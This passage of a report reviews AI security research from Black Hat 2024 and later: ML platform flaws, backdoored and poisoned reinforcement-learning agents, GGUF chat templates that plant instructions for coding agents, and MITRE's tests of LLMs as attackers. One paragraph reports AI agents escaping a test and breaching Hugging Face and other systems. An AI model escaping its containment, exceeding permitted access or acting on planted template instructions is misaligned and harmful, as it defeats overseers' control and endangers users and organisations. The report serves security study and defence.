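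CVE-2024-27132 shows how the two can combine. It affected MLflow, a widely used platform, which can run "recipes", settings files in a format that ought to be harmless. MLflow did not filter the output of a recipe, so a malicious one could place a script in the web page that displayed it. Web developers call this cross-site scripting, and by itself a script in a browser can do little damage. But data scientists often use MLflow inside JupyterLab, a notebook that they open in a browser to write Python code and run it on a server. There the attack went further:

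1. The data scientist runs a recipe from an untrusted source, or one that an attacker has altered on its way across the network.
2. The browser runs the script in the recipe's output.
3. Jupyter does not separate output from the notebook's controls, so the script adds a new cell, fills it with Python and runs it.
4. The Python code runs on the machine that hosts Jupyter.

MLflow's missing filter is an implementation flaw, but the way Jupyter handles output is inherent to its design. Fixing MLflow would not prevent a similar mistake in another library from having the same result. JFrog therefore advised treating every cross-site scripting flaw in a machine learning library as possible code execution, and released a Jupyter extension that isolates the output.

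The division is less clear for missing logins. In their default configuration, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone who could reach them over the network run code on them, because they are built to run users' code and did not require a login. The maintainers of Ray, another platform, disputed a CVE for the same problem because their documentation restricts Ray to tightly controlled networks. JFrog considered that unrealistic. Attackers had already exploited the missing login on thousands of servers, so users were exposed however the flaw was classified. The risk from inherent flaws can also be reduced. Hugging Face still allows datasets to contain scripts, but it changed the default so that running one by accident is much harder.

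The platforms also differed in how they isolated models. KServe kept each model separate, while Seldon Core loaded all of them into one container, where a malicious model could copy or alter the others. JFrog also described how an attack might spread through a company. A data scientist loads a malicious model, the attacker uses the scientist's credentials to infect the company's store of models, and colleagues then load the infected models. JFrog did not demonstrate this attack, but each step used a weakness the researchers had found.

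JFrog expected many more flaws because the platforms were at most about five years old and their developers were seldom security experts. It cited 38 high or critical CVEs in MLflow over two years, far more than in Jenkins, an older tool for building software. The comparison is suggestive, but a new product that attracts many researchers will also get more reports. The practical advice was to require logins, use safetensors and assume that anyone who can upload a model can run code. Harang's rule about checking data at trust boundaries leads to the same advice.

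### Harm that comes from training

None of these precautions stops a backdoor that a model learned in training. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then it behaves as the attacker wanted. It contains no foreign code, so a scanner looking for dangerous instructions would find none, and Safetensors would store the backdoor along with the rest of the weights.

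Black Hat's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) covers backdoors in agents that learn by trial and error, such as those that control vehicles or industrial processes. A self-driving car with a backdoor might behave correctly in every test, then ignore a stop sign that has a certain sticker on it. The speakers included Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute and Jamie Gawith of the University of Bath, whom Martin and Ciappelli (2024) interviewed in *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Bentham's Gaze's *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024) explains that many smaller organisations can't afford to train these agents, so they rely on larger organisations. The smaller organisations then have few ways to tell what else an agent has learned.

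Earlier attacks of this kind depended on full control of training, which made them seem less practical. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, a later paper by Vyas, Caron, Mavroudis and colleagues, studied backdoors that attackers plant in a component or add after training. *Fox in the Henhouse*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, described an attack that needed even less access. It corrupted 3% of the training data through ordinary interactions between agents and their environment. Its success rate peaked above 90%, and it cut the victim's rewards by 80%.

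Training can also make a model unsafe by accident. Chris Wysopal of Veracode, a company that tests code for flaws, argued that LLMs learn from open-source code full of vulnerabilities and write similar ones. His abstract, in tl;dr sec's list, adds that developers using AI produce code faster, so vulnerabilities also appear faster, and testing and repair fall behind. He thought developers made this worse by trusting AI-written code more than code written by people. Attackers might also plant bad examples in public code for models to learn from.

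Wysopal drew on several academic studies. Two well-known studies from before the talk support parts of his case. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Veracode's own *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* tested more than 100 LLMs and found flaws in 45% of the results. All three studies used tasks where security mistakes were likely, so their percentages do not apply to AI-written code in general. The studies also predate the coding models of 2026.

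The argument about speed applies even if AI writes code no worse than people do. A team that produces twice as much code with the same rate of flaws has twice as many flaws to fix. Whether repair falls behind depends on how much AI speeds up the fixing, which these studies did not measure.

### How much of this is specific to generative AI

Hugging Face suffered a real attack in July 2026 that resembled Wiz's research. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, partly through a loader for datasets that include their own scripts. The attacker took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models.

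The attacker was an AI system made up of OpenAI models that had broken out of a test. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of them had earlier exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog file repository connected to the test environment. Wiz had obtained the credentials to SAP's copy of Artifactory in 2024. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new but the individual moves were not.

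Most of the 2024 findings also involved ordinary security weaknesses. The Wiz and JFrog attacks would have worked just as well with a model that sorts photographs, because they relied on missing passwords, careless settings and files that run code. Machine learning made these weaknesses more common because companies adopting it ran strangers' files on shared machines with immature software. It also gave attackers new targets for old techniques. For example, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could register the abandoned name of a deleted model and supply their own files to any system that still fetched the model by name. The problem affected Microsoft's and Google's model catalogues and thousands of open-source projects.

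Some later attacks do depend on an LLM. Many people run LLMs on their own computers from GGUF files, which include a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation for the model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. When a trigger phrase appeared, one attacker's templates inserted a false instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script. The other attacker, Mir2k, hid a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer in the part of the file after the weights, which the software that loads the model does not read. Mir2k later changed the templates so that the LLM began its answers with a command for the user to run that would unpack and start the program. The five models together had 2,428 downloads, but the number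 of victims is probably smaller, since one person can download a model several times and Mir2k's program did nothing until the user ran the command.

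## AI as a security tool: what speakers showed, vendors promised and reporters wrote

Five of the 14 AI Briefings treated AI as a tool rather than a target. Four teams used it to defend systems. The fifth, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, measured how far an LLM could carry out an attack.

### Sorting reports of vulnerabilities

Bill Demirkapi worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws in Microsoft's products and gets them fixed. It handles one of the largest volumes of reports of any company, and someone has to decide which flaws matter most. Demirkapi used fine-tuning, which means training an existing LLM further on examples of a particular task. The centre presumably had plenty of examples in its archive of old reports and the decisions engineers had made about them. According to the abstract in tl;dr sec's list,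 he gave the models three jobs:

- extracting just enough information about a flaw to share with customers;
- predicting key facts about a new report, such as the severity of the flaw;
- working out the underlying cause of a crash from a crash dump, the record a computer saves when a program fails.

The severity predictions are the easiest to check, because Microsoft can compare them with the ratings its engineers eventually give. Overall accuracy would not be enough to judge them, because underrating a serious flaw may leave customers exposed for weeks, while overrating a minor one only wastes some of an engineer's time. The abstract includes no figures for either error.

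Nathan Hamiel, the review board member who hosted the AI meetup, had often called generative AI overhyped. In Kudelski Security's preview of the conference, he added that "overhyped doesn't mean useless". He said generative AI could help with security response, for which he recommended Demirkapi's talk, and with threat hunting, for which he recommended a talk by the Chinese company DBAPPSecurity.

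### Hunting for malware

Hongfei Wang and colleagues at DBAPPSecurity captured a piece of malware in December 2022 from a hacking group they called SAAIWC. An LLM then helped them find the group's other malware among files people had submitted during the year. According to the abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *Threat Hunting with LLM* (2024), the team used an LLM to search for suspicious files by name and to write YARA rules, which are patterns a scanner uses to find related malware.

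Filenames are a sensible place to look for this group's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *New APT Dark Pink Hits Asia-Pacific, Europe With Spear Phishing Tactics* identifies SAAIWC as the group that the security company Group-IB calls Dark Pink, and reports seven confirmed attacks, mainly by spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at particular people). An attachment's name has to interest the target, and an LLM can judge what a name suggests, which a simple keyword search can't do.

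DBAPPSecurity said it was the first to disclose the group's attacks and that the LLM's contribution "amazed" the team. The abstract does not compare the LLM with an analyst using ordinary search tools, so it is hard to tell how much the LLM helped.

Sheng-Hao Ma and colleagues at TXOne Networks presented CuIDA, a system that analyses disguised malware. It follows data from one system call to the next, as a human analyst would, and infers what the program does without running it. They tested it on disguised files that few of the scanners on VirusTotal had flagged, and reported that it detected up to 67% of those that most vendors had missed. This is promising for the hardest cases, but the abstract does not give the rate of false alarms. A scanner that flagged every file would catch all the malware, so analysts need that rate to judge whether they can use the tool.

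The fourth defensive talk was about reinforcement learning. Sara Farmer of DSTL, the British defence ministry's laboratory, and many colleagues trained agents in simulators to choose a response as soon as an attack is detected. They concluded that autonomous defence was feasible on representative networks, and planned more realistic projects for the following year.

### How MITRE tested LLMs as attackers

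Off-the-shelf LLMs largely failed open-ended hacking challenges in 2024, according to MITRE's abstract. The speakers thought this result gave defenders a false sense of security. A model that completes nine out of ten steps fails such a challenge, as does a model that completes none, but an attacker may need help with only one step. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) joked that the current answer to whether an LLM was a threat was "No…. Well maybe but probably not", and presented three tests that could give a more useful answer.

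The first was a multiple-choice exam. A specialist in simulated attacks wrote a scenario about taking over a company's network, and software varied the details so that a model could not rely on memorised answers. The questions covered 46 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. On average, the models answered 70% of the questions correctly. They did well on questions about gathering information on a victim's network and badly on those about brute force, or guessing passwords by trying many of them. The exam tested knowledge, so a model that picked the right command might still fail to carry out an attack with it.

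The second test compared LLMs with BloodHound, a tool that finds routes to powerful accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a network's users and permissions. The researchers generated a random directory and ran 12 of BloodHound's ready-made searches on it. They gave each LLM the same data and a plain-English description of each search, then counted how many of BloodHound's results the model also found. The data averaged about 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, per search. An attacker could run BloodHound instead, so the test shows more about whether a model can make sense of a large network than about whether it gives attackers something new.

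The third test came closest to an attack. CyberLayer is a simulated network in which a model can choose from more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one scenario, each model had to move from one computer to another without guidance. The researchers ran the scenario 15 times per model and counted the actions. Fewer actions were better, because each unnecessary one gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

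*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reported the next results six months later. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on the same type of exam. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 70%, because the 70% was an average over several models and MITRE had planned to add more questions. Newer models from Meta and Mistral also did markedly better than older ones in CyberLayer.

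In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that the Russian group APT28 was using malware called LameHug in attacks. The malware contained plain-language descriptions of tasks and sent them to an LLM hosted on Hugging Face, which turned them into commands, so a scanner would find no malicious instructions in the file. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, interviewed in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), called the operation "fairly primitive" because people had scripted all of the control. His team had already built a nearly identical prototype. Before the report came out, he had worried that his audience at that year's AI Summit would think his talk was science fiction.

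### How far AI has overtaken the 2024 results

AI models have since become very good at finding software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

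Microsoft now has its own AI system for finding flaws, MDASH, which combines several models. Much of the code it searches is private, so commercially available models did not see it in training and have to reason about it, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) lists discoveries in the Windows kernel, Active Directory and other components among that June's fixes. In 2024 Demirkapi presented LLMs as a way to handle reports that were already arriving. Two years later LLMs were producing many of the discoveries, which makes sorting them more important.

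These totals count flaws discovered, often by people who want to fix them, and breaking into a network takes more than finding flaws. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what AI can do in a break-in, because an AI system carried it out. The 2024 finding is therefore out of date for both discovery and attack. MITRE's criticism of the old tests has held up better. Its speakers complained that nobody was testing LLMs together with the tools attackers use, and Microsoft stresses how much engineering MDASH required around its models.

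The proportion of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic, but the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. At Black Hat 2026, David Weston of Microsoft said that AI was helping attackers find and use flaws faster than ever. CIO Dive reports that he called for a move from traditional patching to writing safer software.

### What vendors promised

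Vendors were more confident than the speakers that AI already favoured defenders. In its invitation to the conference, Microsoft (2024) advertised "AI-first end-to-end security" and wrote of AI "tipping the scales in favor of defenders". In *Proud Diamond Sponsor at Black Hat USA* (2024), Palo Alto Networks promised visitors a look at its "Precision AI" technology. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that, at the AI Summit, the founder of Dataminr, which searches public information for early signs of emergencies, described how generative AI could summarise them. Black Hat's *Sponsor Activities* (2024) contains other examples.

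| Company | What it promoted | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot for Security, an assistant for security staff | "Up to 22% faster" work |
| Microsoft | Repeated attacks on its Phi-3 models to find and fix faults | A 75% reduction in harms |
| Palo Alto Networks | "Precision AI" | A demonstration |
| Dataminr | AI summaries of unfolding events | One example, its alerts about the CrowdStrike outage |
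| Broadcom | Security products with generative AI | None |
| Cisco | A workshop that used machine learning to rank incidents | Hands-on practice, no figures |
| Claroty | A robot artist that drew visitors from their selfies | A portrait |

Both measured results came from Microsoft. In its March 2024 launch announcement for Copilot for Security, the company reported that experienced analysts in its own study had worked 22% faster with the tool. This is evidence about the tasks in the study, but it does not show whether a company using the tool would stop more attacks. The 75% figure concerned the safety of a language model, so it does not measure how well AI defends a network. Microsoft also said that it processed 78 trillion signals a day, which measures only how much data it collects.

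Microsoft titled its Main Stage talk "Smarter, Faster, Stronger Security in the Age of AI". According to the abstract, the talk would discuss how Microsoft used threat intelligence and AI to protect itself, but the abstract included no measured results to support the claim in the title.

AI was less prominent on the page of sponsor activities than these examples suggest. Only five of the 24 companies listed mentioned AI or machine learning in describing what they would offer, and one of those was Claroty with its robot. More than half advertised prizes or free merchandise. The page covers a small sample of the 400 exhibitors, and companies used it to attract people to their stands, so it doesn't show how many exhibitors were selling AI.

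Black Hat announced on 6 August that Knostic had won its startup competition, beating DryRun Security, LeakSignal and RAD Security. Knostic sold access controls for LLM assistants, intended to limit each answer to what the person asking needs to know. These controls address the leaks from badly protected files that Harang described in his Briefing, and the win suggests that the problem had become commercially interesting. The finalists pitched their products to a live audience, and Black Hat's announcement included no test of whether Knostic's worked.

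### Researchers who also sold protection

Some of the strongest research at the conference also came from Zenity, Wiz and JFrog, which each sell products that address the dangers they described. Zenity sells security for AI assistants and employee-built bots, Wiz sells software that finds weaknesses in cloud systems, and JFrog sells a repository for software packages and models, along with scanners for them. Wiz was also an official Black Hat partner, although the review board selects the Briefings separately from the sponsored sessions.

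A commercial interest can affect research even when nobody makes anything up. It influences what a company studies, since a seller of bot security has little reason to spend months showing that most bots are harmless. It also encourages dramatic wording, such as Bargury's "remote copilot execution" and Ben-Sasson's "millions" of confidential artifacts. Estimates of how common a problem is, such as Zenity's count of bots per company, need particular care because outsiders usually can't check them.

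Unlike a vendor's promise, a demonstration does not depend on trusting the seller. Bargury released his tools, so other people could run them. The flaws JFrog reported have public catalogue entries that list the affected versions. Wiz's attacks are harder to repeat now that the services have fixed the flaws, but Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP all made changes in response, and they had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Replicate also published its own account. A customer can accept that these attacks worked and still doubt that the weaknesses are common or that the researcher's product is the best remedy.

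Speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft had an interest too, because both companies sell AI and benefit if customers believe its risks are manageable. MITRE paid for its tests from its own research budget and had no commercial security product to promote, which makes it one of the more disinterested sources on the programme.

### How reporters covered it

Wired and Fortune both put "automated phishing machine" in their headlines about Bargury's Copilot talk. The phrase fairly describes Bargury's tool, LOLCopilot, but the headlines leave out that the attacker must first control the victim's account. Cisco Talos' *Threat Source newsletter* (2024), a recap by the networking company's security researchers, used the phrase less accurately. It said Copilot could become such a machine "by leaking personal information", which conflates two of Bargury's demonstrations.

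The trade press gave more space to individual talks. Dark Reading covered Bargury's two Briefings in separate articles, so the unsafe settings in Copilot Studio, which administrators could change, got their own coverage. TechTarget interviewed Harang about threats to LLMs. Reporters with direct access to a speaker can still print the speaker's exaggerations, as TechTarget did with Ben-Sasson's "millions".

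Informa owned both Dark Reading and Black Hat. IOActive's *Black Hat Panel Discussion* (2024) advertised a panel on using AI for defence that Dark Reading's editors hosted at the conference. Before the conference, Dark Reading published *7 Sessions Not to Miss at Black Hat USA 2024* (Har, 2024) by Meny Har, the chief executive of Opus Security, which sells software for managing the repair of vulnerabilities. Har wrote that vulnerability remediation remained the core focus "the artificial intelligence craze notwithstanding", and only one of his seven choices, Demirkapi's talk, was about AI. He wrote the article nine days before that talk, so it is useful as a guide to the schedule but could not report what Demirkapi said.

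CrowdStrike was the biggest subject that August for many people. On 19 July a faulty update from the security company had crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. S&P Global's *Security Summer Camp 2024 and the elephant in the room* (2024) called the outage "a dominant theme" of the week. Splunk's *Black Hat & DEF CON* (2024), a security software vendor's recap, put it first among the conference's themes. CrowdStrike was one of Black Hat's top-tier sponsors and gave away figurines and T-shirts at its stand.

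*Black Hat and DEF CON Roundup 2024* (Crouse, 2024) led with CrowdStrike accepting an award for "Epic Fail". The ceremony was at DEF CON, so this is another case of people remembering the two conferences as one. TechRepublic, which published the article, said it had covered both events remotely. The article listed Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft as a keynote speaker, but she had appeared in a Main Stage talk. *Microsoft Unveils AI Cybersecurity Strategies at Black Hat 2024* (Lowden, 2024), a post on the vendor Blackbird.AI's site, made the same mistake. Confusing Main Stage talks with keynotes may also explain why Fortune described an AI session as a keynote.

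Other writers put AI first. Security Boulevard's *My Take* column (2024) called generative AI's role in companies' resilience the "big takeaway", and mentioned CrowdStrike as an example of what goes wrong when security systems are fragmented. The columnist walked around the exhibition and spoke to vendors. Steve Stone of Rubrik, which sells data protection, told him that AI made large amounts of data harder to manage. Willy Leichter of AppSOC, which sells software for combining security alerts, said that companies struggled to do this. Both may well be right, but the column is better evidence of what exhibitors wanted to talk about than of what researchers had found.

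Attending in person did not make a recap representative, because one person could see only a fraction of the more than 100 Briefings. *Black Hat 2024* (2024), on the site of the software security company Mend.io, reported that "AI was everywhere", although its author also went to talks on critical infrastructure and cyber insurance. World Wide Technology's *Black Hat 2024 recap* (2024) reported "quite a few briefings around AI security", but its writer had decided beforehand to concentrate on them. He had recently joined the company's AI team, and the company was the main sponsor of the AI Summit.
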